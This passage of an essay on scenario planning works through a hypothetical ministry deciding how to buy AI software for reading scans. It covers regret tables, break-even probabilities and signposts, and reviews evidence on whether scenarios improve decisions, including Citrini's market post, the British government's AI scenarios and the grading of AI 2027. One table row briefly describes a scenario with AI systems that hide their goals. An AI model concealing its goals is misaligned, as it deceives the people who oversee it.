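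The post probably pushed down the shares of several companies it named. It described AI agents that avoid card fees and delivery apps that lose their hold on drivers, which explains better than tariffs or a tool for old computer programs why a food delivery company and two payment companies did so much worse than the market. However, the reader may have picked the largest falls, and a proper test would compare these companies with similar ones that Citrini left out. The post's effect on the market as a whole is much less certain.

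Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compared the episode to Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened listeners in 1938 even though announcements during the programme told them it was a play. Krugman's point was that both audiences were already nervous. The comparison may be better than he intended, because reports that a story caused chaos are also easy to believe, and the historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the 1938 panic.

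Krugman also thought the economics were wrong. If AI makes companies more productive, prices fall and other people have more to spend, so total demand needn't shrink. The exception would be if the losers owed a lot of money and had to cut their spending sharply, and Krugman saw no evidence for that. Citrini's story depends on this exception, since it involves $13 trillion of mortgages and heavily indebted software firms. Researchers could investigate whether those debts are large enough to matter. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the post "science fiction". The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal. According to the podcast summary, the market rallied afterwards.

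Citrini had a following among investors, partly because of earlier successful tips, but it described its process in only one sentence of the preface: Shah posed the question and "together we brainstormed the answer". Most of the new readers that weekend trusted the story itself.

### When believing a scenario changes the outcome

People who believe a scenario may act in ways that make it more or less likely. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton called the first effect a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is failing and withdraw their money.

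Share prices are less fragile than that, but they can work in a similar way. Eleven days before the crisis scenario, Citrini wrote of software companies that "the threat of a threat was enough to reprice them". A company whose shares have dropped finds it harder to raise money and to keep staff paid partly in shares. Its customers may also ask for discounts, so a story about its decline can contribute to that decline. A 6% fall on one day won't do this by itself, but a widely shared belief that lasts a year might.

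The ministry could cause something similar by publishing Motorway, the scenario in which AI reads most routine scans alone. Suppose 300 doctors a year would normally start training as radiologists, and a fifth of them choose another specialty because of the scenario. Hospitals would then lose 60 future radiologists a year, and by the early 2030s they would be under more pressure to let AI read scans without supervision.

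Toll Road could have the opposite effect. If the director takes it seriously and limits price rises in the first contract, the companies can't raise their prices by half. Someone reading the file in 2032 might conclude that the group had worried about nothing, although the scenario had prompted the limit that prevented the increase. So a scenario isn't necessarily bad because it didn't come true, and if it did, people's reactions to it may have contributed. Shell's planners wanted this kind of influence when they took their crisis scenario to governments to encourage energy saving.

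Authors can deal with part of the problem by stating what they assume readers will do. The ministry's group might estimate a 25% chance of a steep price rise if the ministry signs the standard contract and an 8% chance if it signs one that limits increases. The director can then see how much the group expects the limit to reduce the risk, and the group can still defend both estimates whichever contract the director chooses.

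### Signs of earned trust

A reader who can't question the authors can still look for a few things in the document. None guarantees that a scenario is a good guide to the future, but each makes it harder for the authors to mislead others or themselves.

Scenario writers should name the assumptions that would undermine the scenario if they were false. In the Toll Road scenario, one such assumption is that a new company needs three years to win approval. A list of forty assumptions, all given equal weight, is nearly as unhelpful as none, because the reader can't tell which to check.

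A scenario should state what its authors stand to gain from it, what they own and who paid for the work. Citrini promises its readers that they will "never have to ask 'what's the trade?'", and on 11 February it was recommending companies whose products AI can't replace. Investors frightened by the crisis scenario might well have bought such shares. This doesn't show that Citrini wrote the post to move prices, and a firm that studies markets for a living may know more about them than a disinterested professor. But readers should learn of the interest from the scenario itself. The ministry should likewise disclose that its director will sign the contracts the stories discuss.

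A signpost is an observable event or measure that shows which scenario the world is moving towards. *Climate scenarios*, advice from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), recommends choosing signposts that would trigger a review of assumptions or a change in strategy. Citrini's memo gives dates for many of its events. For example, job openings in the United States fall below 5.5 million in October 2026. Anyone can look up the real figure, but the date is useful as a signpost only if the memo also explains what to conclude if the figure turns out wrong. The ministry could write, "If no regulator in a comparable country has approved unsupervised reading by December 2028, we will cut our estimate for fast progress from 40% to 20%."

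When authors correct a published scenario, they should keep the old version available, date and explain each change, and put a notice at the top of the story, where readers of the original will see it. A lack of corrections is hard to interpret in a scenario published last month, but in a three-year-old scenario about AI it probably means that nobody has checked.

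## Testing a decision against the scenarios

However far the minister trusts the four stories, the director of diagnostic services still has to decide in 2027 what to buy. The scenarios help her only if somebody works out how each choice would turn out in each future. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. List the options, including waiting and whatever everybody already favours.
2. Score every option in every scenario.
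3. Look for a *robust option*, one that does acceptably in all of them.
4. Work out each option's *regret* in each scenario, meaning how much worse it does than the best choice for that scenario.
5. If the choice is still open, ask how likely a scenario would have to be to change it.
6. Set signposts and review dates, so that somebody notices when the world moves.

### Three ways to spend the money

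The ministry considers three options. A long contract would supply every hospital with one company's software until 2032. A staged purchase would equip a quarter of the hospitals first, with a break clause that lets the ministry walk away in spring 2029. Or the ministry could buy nothing yet and teach radiographers, who operate the scanners, to read simple X-rays. (New radiologists wouldn't qualify in time.)

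The group estimates the net benefit of each option up to 2032, in millions of pounds, compared with carrying on as now:

| Option | Motorway (fast, many) | Toll Road (fast, few) | Country Lanes (slow, many) | Single Track (slow, few) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long contract | 60 | 40 | −30 | −50 |
| Staged purchase | 40 | 30 | 5 | −5 |
| Wait and train staff | 0 | −20 | 20 | 15 |

The long contract works very well if AI can soon read scans alone. In Single Track, the ministry spends years paying for software while a specialist still checks every report. Waiting works out worst in Toll Road, where the ministry ends up buying at the higher price and has trained people for work that AI now does.

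Whether an option is robust depends on how large a loss the director will accept. She says the ministry could absorb £10 million, and only the staged purchase stays within that limit in every scenario. If she had ruled out any loss, none of the three options would have been robust.

The group calculates each option's regret by subtracting its figure from the best figure in the same column. In Single Track, the best figure is 15, so the long contract's regret is 15 − (−50), or 65.

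| Option | Motorway | Toll Road | Country Lanes | Single Track | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long contract | 0 | 0 | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| Staged purchase | 20 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait and train staff | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

A common rule, *least worst regret*, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the staged purchase, with 20.

The staged purchase isn't the best choice in any of the four futures, and a director who felt sure of Motorway would think it a waste of £20 million. Schoemaker and Phadnis warn that leaders with only one future in mind may reject flexible strategies for this reason. They compare such strategies to options on the future, where you pay a little to enter and commit more once you know more.

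### How much the probabilities matter

The group thought many and few suppliers equally likely, so it can average the two fast columns and the two slow ones. If *p* is the chance of fast progress, the expected benefits in millions are:

- Long contract: 50p − 40(1 − p) = 90p − 40
- Staged purchase: 35p + 0(1 − p) = 35p
- Wait and train staff: −10p + 17.5(1 − p) = 17.5 − 27.5p

The staged purchase beats waiting when 35p is more than 17.5 − 27.5p, which means p is above 0.28. It beats the long contract when 35p is more than 90p − 40, which means p is below about 0.73. These two values of p are the *break-even probabilities*. At the group's estimate of 40%, the staged purchase is worth £14 million, waiting £6.5 million and the long contract −£4 million.

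Suppose the group's members put the chance of fast progress anywhere from 30% to 60%. They don't need to agree, because the staged purchase has the highest expected benefit across that range. The even split between suppliers doesn't matter much either. For any p from 0.34 to 0.63, the staged purchase has the highest expected benefit whatever the chance of many suppliers, even if that chance differs between fast and slow futures.

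The same calculation shows that the disagreement over Toll Road's probability, with estimates from 10% to 35%, doesn't change the choice. If the other three regions share the remaining probability in their original proportions, the staged purchase comes to £12 million against £9.8 million for the runner-up at 10%, and £17 million against £4.3 million at 35%.

A rough range is not always enough to make a choice. If no supplier will accept a break clause, the ministry must choose between the long contract and waiting, and the break-even becomes 49%, near the middle of most people's estimates. Signing the long contract costs £22 million more than waiting if the true chance is 30%, and £25 million less if it is 70%. The director would probably do better to go back and bargain for a break clause than to try to narrow the estimate. At 49%, a contract with a break clause is worth £13 million more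 than either alternative, so she could afford to pay a good deal for one.

Rough probability ranges also fail when a loss is enormous and unlikely. Spending £100 million to prevent a £10 billion disaster is worthwhile if the disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening. If experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, a government can't use this calculation to decide whether to spend the money.

### What a regret table hides

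Britain's energy system operator has used least worst regret to plan its network. It is looking for a replacement because the rule's answer depends on which scenarios somebody chose to include, as Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) explain in *CSNP*, a note written for the operator. They call the rule's objectivity "illusory". It seems objective, and is popular, because nobody has to state how likely the scenarios are.

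The ministry can see this by adding a fifth story, in which a scandal in 2030 makes regulators withdraw approval from every AI system. The group scores the long contract at −80, the staged purchase at −45 and waiting at 25. The largest regret is now 70 for the staged purchase and 60 for waiting, so waiting wins. Under this rule, the scandal counts as much as Motorway, however unlikely the scandal is. If the ministry compared expected benefits instead, the scandal would need a probability of nearly 10% for waiting to come out ahead.

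Adding an option can also change the winner, even if nobody would choose it. Suppose an official suggests buying a scanner manufacturer, which would gain £70 million in Single Track and lose £200 million everywhere else. This is a bad option, with a largest regret of 260. But it raises the best possible result in Single Track from 15 to 70, so the staged purchase's regret there rises to 75, and waiting wins again with a largest regret of 60. An official who wanted to wait could have suggested it for that reason. Dent and colleagues point out that interested parties can exploit the rule in this way.

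It can also happen by accident. Kvekvetsia (2024) compares three investments that cost 10, 20 and 30 to build and 14, 4 and 1 to run per unit of demand, when demand might be 1, 4 or 6 units. Their largest regrets are 58, 8 and 7, so the third investment is chosen. If the first one's running cost falls from 14 to 11, the largest regrets become 40, 8 and 10. The first is still by far the worst, but the second is now chosen instead of the third. The third has the lowest expected cost in both cases.

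The problem comes from looking only at the largest regret. If the ministry instead weights each regret by its region's probability, the averages are 16.5 for the staged purchase, 24 for waiting and 34.5 for the long contract, which is the same order as before. Dent and colleagues therefore prefer explicit probabilities, tested by varying them along with the costs and the scenarios. They accept that when people can't agree on the distant future, it may be enough to set limits on many of the probabilities, as the ministry's group did.

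Least worst regret is still a reasonable cross-check. When it points to a different option than expected benefits do, the group should find the scenario or option responsible and ask whether it should have that much influence. Ofgem's *Decision making for future energy systems* (2020), a report for Britain's energy regulator, listed concerns about the method. *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (2025) adds that many energy studies calculate regret over only a handful of scenarios, and that others call a measure "no-regret" without calculating any regret.

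Neither method corrects wrong payoffs, and the ministry's payoffs are guesses. The group can still check how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. At a 40% chance of fast progress, waiting would do as well as the leading option if training radiographers were worth £12.5 million more in both slow regions. That would be a large error for a programme valued at £15–20 million there, but a conceivable one, so training costs are worth rechecking. The table also assumes that the ministry's choice doesn't affect which future occurs. A long national contract might drive other companies out of the market. If it cut the chance of having many suppliers from 50% to 20%, the contract's expected benefit would fall from −£4 million to −£10 million.

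### The British government's AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science tells departments to run a workshop in which each group takes one scenario, imagines living in it and marks every policy option "robust", "redundant" or "in need of modification". The groups then combine their marks in a table. Options that work in every scenario can go ahead, those that work in none need revising, and those that work in some become contingency plans. *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), the office's worksheet for facilitators, allows an hour for marking and half an hour for comparing results, and tells groups not to change a scenario to make a policy work better.

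The mark "redundant" needs care because it can be confused with failure. *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), the Government Office for Science's blank table for the same exercise, uses "will not work" instead. A training programme for radiographers could be redundant in Motorway because AI does the job, which is much better than the programme failing. The marks also can't show that one failure costs ten times as much as another. The office admits that a single workshop is "rough and ready" and may need repeating.

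In June 2026 GO-Science published five AI scenarios for 2030, meant as a shared starting point for such tests across government. It built its 2023 set by combining five uncertainties into 32 possible futures, cutting those to 13 and letting experts vote for five. The new set uses the same method with six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation.

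| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Limited use, few jobs lost, harms mostly contained |
| Open Frontier | The same | Freely available models nearly match the best, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | An economic boom, with people still checking most work |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Two American companies dominate, and unemployment reaches recession levels |
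| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all mental tasks | Rapid growth and an arms race, with AI systems that hide their goals |

GO-Science left British government policy out of all five scenarios, so a department can add its own policy and see what changes. It also left out likelihoods, so a department that wants a break-even probability has to supply its own estimates. The scenarios are deliberately broad, and GO-Science encourages teams to write more specific versions for their own areas.

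The health ministry would learn something from trying to place GO-Science's scenarios on its own grid. Transformation Economy is close to Toll Road because it has two dominant suppliers, although GO-Science expects most AI in that scenario to be affordable. Augmented Growth is harder to place. AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but law and custom keep people involved, so a specialist might still check every scan. By the ministry's definition that counts as "slow progress", even though the software is excellent. Waiting for better software would be pointless in that future, but a change in the rules could move the ministry from the slow column to the fast one within months. The grid combines what AI can do with what people allow it to do, so the group might want to separate them.

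People tend to find that the policy they favour survives the scenarios. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) lists confirmation bias as a limitation of the method and suggests asking what might break the policy. The ministry could ask opponents of the long contract to score it in the Motorway scenario and supporters to score it in Single Track.

Around 2011 Alchemy, a chemical producer that Schoemaker and Phadnis describe, tested its supply-chain strategy for Asia and the Pacific against four scenarios and gave priority to projects that could succeed in several of them. By mid-2014 the projects that suited most scenarios were going smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one.

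### Writing one plan out in full

Workshop participants spend a few minutes testing each option against each scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, recommends much more work on a single option. The project later applied the same test to its own Plan A by writing a believable story in which the policy works. At every step, the writer has to ask what happens next and whether each actor is still following its own incentives.

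The method can expose several kinds of weakness. A call for "democratic, multinational development" of very capable AI may turn out to have no content once the writer has to say who does what. A plan to retrain office workers may assume that AI leaves them other jobs to move into. A plan to "beat China" may stop at victory, without explaining what the winner does before its rival catches up. The scenario's writers also caught a mistake of their own. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, then realised that neither could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

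The AI Futures Project also lists the drawbacks of scenarios. Readers may argue over unimportant details, because a story doesn't show which ones the plan depends on. Busy officials may not have time to read it. Writers can become too confident in the future they have described, and their policy may fail in others. The project therefore says that a policy should also work in many other plausible worlds, and treats a good story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. One reader objected that some governments don't follow their incentives. This is a serious problem for stories in which a few leaders make the crucial decisions, but a writer could address it by adding a version in which a leader acts on impulse.

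For the ministry, the method would be most useful on the staged purchase, because that is the option its original table favours. Suppose the group writes out the spring of 2029 in Single Track. The software has disappointed everyone, but a quarter of the hospitals have reorganised their work around it, the supplier is offering a discount, and the official who must cancel the contract is the one who signed it. She may well let the contract run. If she does, the staged purchase might be worth −25 in Country Lanes and −40 in Single Track, instead of 5 and −5. Its expected benefit would fall from £14 million to −£5.5 million, well behind waiting. The staged purchase would still win under least worst regret, with a worst regret of 55 against 60 for the next option. The case for staging therefore depends on whether the ministry would use the break clause.

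### Signposts and review dates

The director can make that more likely by deciding in advance what would count as a reason to cancel. The group has already said that it will cut its estimate for fast progress from 40% to 20% if no comparable country has approved unsupervised reading by December 2028. Suppose it expects an approval by then with a 70% chance if progress is fast and a 20% chance if progress is slow. The probability of fast progress and no approval is then 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the probability of slow progress and no approval is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If no approval comes, the probability of fast progress is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48) = 20%. If an approval does come, the same calculation gives 70%.

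This is a good signpost because it can change the decision. At 20%, the estimate is below the break-even of 28%, so the original table favours waiting. At 70%, it is just below 73%, so the ministry would continue in stages rather than rush into a long contract. The group would have to score its options again in 2029, since it would already have paid for the first stage, but it would have an indication of which option to prefer.

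The ministry might watch these four things:

| Signpost | Review date | What the ministry would reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| No comparable country has approved unsupervised reading | December 2028 | Using the break clause |
| Specialists correct fewer than 1 in 200 AI reports at the first hospitals | Every six months | Equipping the other hospitals sooner |
| Fewer than four companies sell approved systems | December 2028 | Demanding a limit on price rises before the second stage |
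| Applications to train as a radiologist fall by a fifth | Every autumn | Paying for more training places |

Each signpost has to come early enough to be useful. A warning in December 2028 leaves time to cancel a contract in the spring, but any warning that year comes too late to train a new radiologist by 2032. The ministry has to fund that training before it knows whether it will need the radiologists.

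RAND's Sarma and colleagues make the same point about mass job losses, since governments need years to prepare retraining programmes and unemployment insurance. They recommend that security measures respond as soon as AI demonstrates a dangerous ability, while help for workers can follow measured effects on jobs and support for research should continue whatever the forecasts. They also recommend rethinking any plan that assumes slow progress if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI automates more than half of AI research.

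Both triggers need sharper definitions. According to GO-Science, METR's estimate of the length of software tasks that AI could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It doubled about every three months, and at that pace it would pass two working weeks before the end of 2026. But METR's record for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was only a little over three hours in May. Two officials using METR's data correctly could therefore declare the trigger met a year apart. GO-Science adds that neither figure implies AI can work as independently on messier tasks. The second trigger depends on figures that AI companies keep private, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge.

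They also warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but no single one changed policy much. People find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance, and they argue about what it means once AI has crossed it. This is a good reason not to tie a national AI strategy to one number. The argument is less convincing for a contract with a fixed break date, where the greater danger is that nobody will want to admit a mistake. A sensible compromise is to make the review automatic but leave its outcome open, and to have someone other than the director chair it.

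Reviews work better when someone collects evidence between them. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces, had 15 experts assess about 100 signals every quarter. They cut the list to the 20 or 30 most relevant and debated those with managers. Schoemaker and Phadnis report that this helped the agency notice a slowdown in companies' use of radio tags for tracking goods and adjust its plans sooner.

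They think the most valuable signals are sometimes those that fit none of the scenarios, because they suggest that the set needs revising. Shell, the Pentagon and Mikhail Gorbachev all failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989. The ministry could keep a list of signals that don't fit. For example, if patients began paying a foreign website to read their scans overnight, that would fit none of the four scenarios, and the group should ask whether it needs a fifth.

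## Whether scenario planning improves decisions

Researchers have good evidence that scenario planning changes judgement, mixed evidence that it improves the decision process, and almost no evidence that it improves outcomes. In the ministry's case, a change in judgement might mean that the director now prefers the staged purchase to the long contract. A better process might mean that she considers more options and hears the hospital buyer's objection before she signs. A better outcome might mean that patients wait less in 2032 and the ministry wastes less money.

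### Why outcomes are hard to measure

The staged purchase was a sensible choice, but whichever future arrives, a critic in 2032 will be able to point to a rejected option that would have done better. One result is weak evidence of how well somebody chose, since a careless decision can also look brilliant afterwards.

Comparing many organisations would normally average out luck, but not if they all face the same future. If forty hospitals chose between the same three options and AI had progressed slowly by 2032, all those that had waited would look wise, whether or not they had used scenarios. Researchers would therefore need decisions on unrelated subjects, or decisions made over several decades. Companies also rarely publish their strategies, and no two practise scenario planning in quite the same way.

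Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) studied British water suppliers and IT consultancies, and found that scenario use was associated with higher profits and higher returns on capital. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the causation could run the other way, since a company that is doing well can more easily spare its managers for a week of workshops. Reviewers for the European Environment Agency examined 52 pieces of research in 2009 and found no other study that measured the effect of scenario planning on an organisation's performance.

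Most of the remaining evidence consists of success stories like Shell's. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such accounts "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint", because they show neither the method's limits nor how it works. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, later observed that most of the literature still asserts that scenarios help but rarely offers sound evidence.

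### Three workshops with transport experts

Evidence about judgement is easier to collect, because researchers can question people before and after they use scenarios. Earlier experiments used students, including the two from the 1990s with conflicting results on confidence. Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts invited by three American transport agencies, each of which wanted advice on what to build over the next 30 years. The experts knew the region or industry well and included owners of freight companies and government planners.

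Each workshop took a day and went like this:

1. A few days beforehand, the experts filled in a questionnaire. For each proposed investment, such as a highway or a rail line, they said whether the agency should make it and how sure they were.
2. The researchers assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of organisations in each group, and sent out a brochure describing it.
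3. In the morning, each group discussed its own scenario. Members then divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that future, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and showed their votes with poker chips. They filled in the questionnaire again.
4. After lunch, everybody saw all the scenarios, compared the groups' votes and discussed which investments were useful in most of them. They then filled in the questionnaire a third time.

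At a state transport department, 55% of 343 judgements changed between the first and last questionnaires, either in the advice or in how sure the expert was. At an ocean port, 69.5% of 285 judgements changed. Yet the port experts' average confidence hardly changed, going from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 means certain. At the transport department, the experts were "highly certain" of 158 judgements before the workshop and 157 after.

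Those percentages probably overstate the effect of the scenarios. The agencies had no control group because they needed advice from everyone they had invited, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed without the scenarios. The port's questionnaire picked up smaller shifts than the department's because it offered seven levels of confidence instead of four. Average confidence also stayed stable, as one would expect if many experts were wavering at random.

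The direction of the changes is stronger evidence that the scenarios influenced the experts. The researchers looked at the judgements that port experts changed after working with a single scenario. Where an expert's group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47% across all investments. Where the group had voted it wasteful, 69% went against it, compared with 53% overall. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so the experts couldn't have picked futures that suited their opinions. But the experts had just voted on the same investments with poker chips in front of colleagues, and some may have wanted to stay consistent with their votes.

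So people who read a single scenario are drawn to whatever works in it. A director who had read only Motorway would probably have come to like the long contract, and anyone who wanted that contract could have given her only that scenario to read.

Experts were least likely to change the judgements they were most confident in. In both workshops, about 36% of these judgements changed after one scenario, compared with roughly 70% of the other judgements at the transport department. Part of this difference comes from the scale, because experts could not raise their confidence above the top level.

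The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people want more flexibility. Its 27 experts chose a strategy for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings. The least flexible strategy committed the agency to specific projects, and the most flexible only set money aside for that kind of infrastructure.

| Strategy | Before the workshop | After all the scenarios |
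|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65.2% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 23.1% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7.4% | 11.4% |

The shift is large, but participants could guess which answer was expected, because the questionnaire stated how flexible each strategy was and they had just spent a day considering how differently the future might turn out. The statistical tests also treated the 351 answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people.

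More flexibility isn't always better. If a region will need a bridge in every scenario, the agency should build it. The experts' move towards flexibility improved their judgement only if they had undervalued flexibility before, and the workshop couldn't show whether they had. They also weren't accountable for their advice. Phadnis and colleagues make no claim about long-run performance. They suggest following organisations that use scenarios continually, since continual use may affect people differently from a one-day workshop.

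### Leaving a strategy that has stopped working

In a game, researchers can know which strategy is best and check whether players find it. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business simulation with many rounds in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to switch to the winning strategy. The exercise worked indirectly, by helping them believe in a new strategy.

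This is the closest researchers have come to showing that scenario planning improves outcomes, but the game they used rewarded switching strategies. An exercise that merely made people more inclined to switch would also have done well in it, and would have done badly in a game where the old strategy recovered after two poor rounds. Real managers don't know in advance whether a struggling strategy will recover, so a fairer test would include both kinds of game.

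The exercise helped less when players had been very successful with the old strategy. NASA's leaders in Houston, who rejected the scenario involving commercial partners, had also had decades of success. If the result holds outside the laboratory, scenario planning helps least in organisations that have had the least practice at changing course.

Another experiment with students tested *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same facts in a different way. For example, a director might approve software that "finds 95 of every 100 cancers" but refuse software that "misses 5 of every 100". Meissner and Wulf (2013), whose results Phadnis and colleagues summarise, found that using scenarios reduced this bias, which is an improvement in judgement because the two descriptions contain the same information. Their students also rated their own decisions as better,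 but this is much weaker evidence, because the Turkish students had rated their scenarios highly even though their forecasts got worse.

Advocates describe this evidence more generously. Chermack and colleagues write of scenario planning's "proven advantages" for strategy, learning and decision-making, but "proven" is too strong. They cite Schoemaker's 1993 experiments, in which students became no more accurate, and a 2023 review of reviews by Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette, which can show what the field agrees on but can't replace experiments that nobody has run. Phadnis and colleagues noticed that two well-known surveys of the literature, from 2005 and 2010, didn't mention any empirical tests. Schoemaker, one of Chermack's co-authors, called the evidence for scenarios "anecdotal" in 2004.

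### A company that froze and a company that changed

In *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, Hodgkinson and Wright (2002) describe a scenario exercise they ran for a company they call Beta Co. The exercise went badly, and their account is unusually valuable because few consultants publish their failures.

Beta's managers already knew they were in trouble. In interviews beforehand, one said that if the company went on as it was, "in 10 years from now we won't be here". But they were also afraid to change, and another manager described them as "talented amateurs" in the businesses they might move into. Some said the decision belonged to the board, and others said there was no hurry.

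Hodgkinson and Wright explain this with what the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann called *defensive avoidance*. In Janis and Mann's theory, people who see serious risks both in carrying on and in changing, and who have given up hope of a better solution, protect themselves from the stress by putting the decision off, passing it to someone else, or exaggerating the merits of what they are already doing.

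The scenarios made things worse at Beta by showing that new technology would eventually replace its main product and that none of the managers' alternatives worked in every future. The company carried on as before. Hodgkinson and Wright also blame the chief executive, whose behaviour strengthened the team's defences.

Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues (2008), in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, compared Beta with a successful intervention at CBC, a whisky bottler in Glasgow that wanted to increase its output by 25%. During the workshops an outsider challenged the managers' assumptions, and one manager concluded, "we are being stuffed by our customers". CBC was paying to store large stocks of empty bottles and labels, and it kept rearranging production for customers who ordered at short notice, a flexibility it had regarded as its great strength. The managers proposed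 that CBC run the supply chain for its whole parent group, and a director interviewed eighteen months later said that it now did.

The researchers had asked both teams the same seven questions before the workshops. They then sorted the managers' relevant remarks using Janis and Mann's theory:

| Share of remarks | Beta Co | CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the current strategy is not a serious risk | 0% | 40% |
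| Changing the strategy is a serious risk | 10% | 0% |
| Finding a better strategy is realistic | 0% | 10% |
| Finding a better strategy is unrealistic | 16% | 1% |
| Delaying, passing the decision on or exaggerating the current strategy's merits | 33% | 13% |

Wright and colleagues suggest interviewing managers first and reconsidering a standard scenario exercise if their answers resemble those of Beta's managers. This advice is easy to follow and probably sound, but it rests on two companies that, as the researchers accept, differed in leadership, power and much else. The researchers also classified the remarks themselves, presumably knowing how each case had turned out.

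The comparison also counts a change of strategy as success. CBC's new role may well have been an improvement, but the researchers give no figures for its profits after the change. Beta's managers had no option that worked across the scenarios, so carrying on may have been the least bad choice. If so, the exercise didn't necessarily fail, because it led them to a correct conclusion, even if an unwelcome one.

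CBC's experience also fits poorly with the strategy game, which suggests that success makes people slow to switch strategies. One of CBC's managers said the company had doubled in size in ten years. Perhaps CBC found switching easy because its new strategy gave it a larger role and didn't require it to stop bottling whisky. Beta's managers would have had to enter businesses they didn't understand.

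The ministry's director is in a better position than Beta's managers because the staged purchase gives her a tolerable option. If all three options had failed badly in Single Track, it would have been wise for the group to look for a fourth before showing her the table. The European Environment Agency's reviewers similarly concluded from Beta that managers may reject scenarios whose threats have no workable response.

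Even a workable response may not be enough if the person in charge wants something else. O'Keefe and Wright's *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions* describes another failed exercise, in which colleagues pressed hard for a fragile strategy to be rethought, but the chief executive's ambitions prevailed.

Managers can also spend too much time on scenarios of the distant future, leaving less for current work. *Scenario Planning, Strategic Practice and Top Management Team Hyperopia* follows the leaders of a British defence contractor, given the pseudonym Defenserve, for 18 months from May 2010. They used scenarios heavily and had clear views of futures 5 to 50 years away, but they took little interest in daily operations and couldn't win their staff's commitment to change. The researchers don't claim that scenarios caused this. The company's contracts ran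 for 10 to 15 years, which would have encouraged the leaders to look far ahead anyway, and several of them had come from the armed forces and were used to giving orders.

### Scenarios written in a hurry

Beta, CBC and Defenserve all put serious effort into their scenarios. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, hundreds of scenarios appeared within months. In *A reflection on the mass production of scenarios in response to COVID-19*, Cairns and Wright doubted that these would be much use to the people affected. Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, tested this doubt on 213 scenarios from 43 publications.

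Authors with no link to the organisations or people concerned, mostly consultants, wrote 77% of the scenarios on their own. Decision-makers were involved in only 25 of them. About three-quarters were simple snapshots, often a single paragraph or a few bullet points, and the most common set was a best case, a worst case and something in between. Only five organisations revisited their scenarios before the first wave ended. One of them, the accountancy firm PwC, updated its figures in June but reprinted its two May scenarios word for word.

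Of the 43 publications, 16 (37%) included advice on what to do. Crawford and Wright give the figure as 7.5% because they divided the number of publications by the number of scenarios. The best were very practical. For example, Minnesota's health department worked with education experts on three scenarios for the school year and listed steps for schools to take, such as marking safe distances in waiting areas.

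Two raters who didn't know what the researchers expected to find classified the scenarios. This helps guard against bias, since Wright had co-written the original criticism. But the sample consists largely of published scenarios in English. Consultancies publish scenarios to attract clients, while a hospital that carefully developed its own had no reason to publish them. The study is therefore good evidence of what the public saw in 2020, but weaker evidence of how organisations prepared.

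Some scenarios were poor for reasons other than haste. The European Environment Agency's reviewers describe a project at a Dutch planning institute whose members interpreted their own axes in three contradictory ways and never resolved the disagreement. The reviewers also cite an examination of 20 scenario studies of American national security, published in 1999, two years before the attacks of 11 September. It found that the scenarios mostly extended current worries and rarely included anything startling.

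All these judgements of quality also assume that good practice leads to good decisions. The criteria are sensible, but researchers haven't agreed on a standard set, although Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) have proposed one in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*. Crawford and Wright couldn't find out what effect any of the 213 scenarios had on its readers. A hospital manager who ordered more masks after reading three bullet points in March 2020 may have gained more than a board did from a well-run workshop in July.

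## Whether scenarios have helped people judge the future of AI

Crawford and Wright couldn't find out what the COVID-19 scenarios did for their readers. Scenarios about AI are easier to check, because several describe 2025 and 2026 in detail and most of that period has passed. Such a scenario might have described what happened, changed what readers believed or planned, or made their beliefs more accurate. It could have been accurate but forgotten, or have changed readers' beliefs without making them more accurate.

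### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027* is the easiest scenario to grade, because Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wanted people to grade it. They gave their goal as "predictive accuracy" and included many dated figures. In February 2026, two of them graded the predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the pace of each measure with the scenario and concluded that actual progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

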